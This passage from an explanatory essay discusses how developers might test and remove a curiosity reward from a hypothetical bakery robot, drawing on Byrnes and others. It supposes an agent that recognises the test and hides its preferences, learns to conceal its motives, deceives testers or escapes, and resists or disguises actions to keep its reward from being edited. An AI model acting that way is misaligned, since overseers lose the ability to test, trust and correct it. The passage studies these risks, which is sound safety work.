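The developers could not tell whether the robot still wanted knowledge for its own sake just by watching it check the oven. Amayuelas and colleagues propose a test of curiosity that could help. Designers offer an agent several actions that are about equally useful for its task, see whether it prefers the most informative one, and check whether the preference disappears without the curiosity signal. If the robot still chose to count speckles long after its curiosity reward had ended, its values would have outlasted the reward. But a capable robot might recognise the test and avoid counting speckles until the test was over.

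Byrnes also warns that developers might switch curiosity off too late, and that they might have to find the right moment by trial and error. A bad schedule in *CDE* wasted only computing time, but a failed trial with a more capable learner could produce an agent that tried to deceive its testers or escape. Byrnes says he has no great answer to this.

Suppose the bread company trains ten robots and removes curiosity from the first after one month, from the second after two, and so on up to ten. If robots that stay curious for more than six months learn to hide their motives, four of the ten will be dangerous, and those four may also get the best scores. Starting with the shortest period and lengthening it gradually would be safer, but the company would have to stop while longer training still seemed to help, and a competitor might not stop. Chen and colleagues' automatic method wouldn't solve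 this, because it adjusts curiosity according to the score and doesn't measure danger.

The agent might also resist an update that would end its curiosity, just as a robot that wanted discoveries might disguise its sensor orders to avoid having its reward edited. A robot that wanted only bread would not object, and might even remove the drive itself. So curiosity would be harder to remove from a robot that wanted discoveries for their own sake than from one that already treated them as a means to something else.

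Byrnes doesn't think developers can realistically make it impossible for a highly capable agent to interfere with changes to its values. They would therefore have to make the learner willing to be corrected before it could resist, possibly while curiosity still supplied most of its reward.
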